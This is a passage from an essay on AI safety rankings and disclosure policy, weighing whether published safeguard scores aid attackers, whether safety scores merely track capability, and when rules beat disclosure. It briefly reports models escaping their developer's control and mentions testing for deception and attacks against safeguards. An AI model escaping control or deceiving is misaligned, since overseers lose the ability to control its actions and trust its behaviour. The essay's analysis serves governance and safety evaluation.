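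Attackers can use a ranking of safeguards to choose which model to target. The added risk is small when the weakness is easy to find anyway. Some of the attacks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used material from public forums that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes, and an attacker can try four models in an afternoon. Secrecy is more useful for a new attack that took an expert months to develop.

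Testers can usually publish the score without the method, after giving the developer private notice and a deadline, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with facial analysis software. A deadline is less useful for a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't fix their copies. In that case even the score may help attackers more than it helps anyone else.

A high hazard score can also work as an advertisement. No carmaker would boast about a poor crash rating, but an AI developer might welcome evidence that its model could break into well-defended computer systems, because this also suggests to customers, investors and armed forces that the model is unusually capable. Publishing the danger that remains after safeguards, such as what an attacker could get from the model for $1,000, avoids this problem. Regulators still need to know the model's underlying ability, and they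 could require stronger safeguards as it rises, so that a high score also brings obligations.

The objection that safety scores may merely track general capability is harder to answer. Sheahan and Carroll compared their ranking of models, based on ordinary conversations, with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages high-stakes situations to look for behaviour such as deception. For the 11 models in both, the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. This may mean ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or following instructions poorly, in which case both rankings mostly measure quality. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

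If a safety score mostly reflects general capability, a developer could climb the ranking just by building a more capable model, which it would do anyway, so the ranking would not change its conduct. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing each model with others of similar capability. Suppose models with a capability score of 150 average 80 on safety, and safety rises by five points for every ten points of capability. A model with a capability score of 170 would then be expected to score 90 on safety. If it scores 85, it is less safe than expected for its capability, even though it scores above the average for models at 150.

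Some safety measures reflect more than a model's general ability. In FAR.AI's ranking, the gap between the strongest and weakest safeguards is far larger than one would expect from differences in general ability.

### Where a rule would work better

The case for banning leaded petrol instead of labelling it also applies to safeguards against AI misuse. A ranking that leads three out of four developers to improve their safeguards achieves little if attackers can use the fourth developer's model, so a minimum standard for all developers is better.

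Disclosure also works poorly when a single failure could be catastrophic, because buyers, insurers and regulators can respond only after they have seen a bad result. It can't do much about failures too rare to measure, either. No one could afford to run enough trials to show that a model will escape its developer's control less than once in ten million tasks, so a published rate would be close to guesswork.

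The main argument against early rules is that they may be wrong. *Trust but Verify* warns that governments that act too soon risk locking in ineffective policies, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious harm. The risk of error is a good reason for caution about detailed instructions for building a model, but a weaker objection to limits on a few dangerous practices, such as training a model with strong hacking abilities on computers connected to the internet. OpenAI adopted such a limit itself after its models escaped, and an inspector could check compliance without estimating the probability of another escape.
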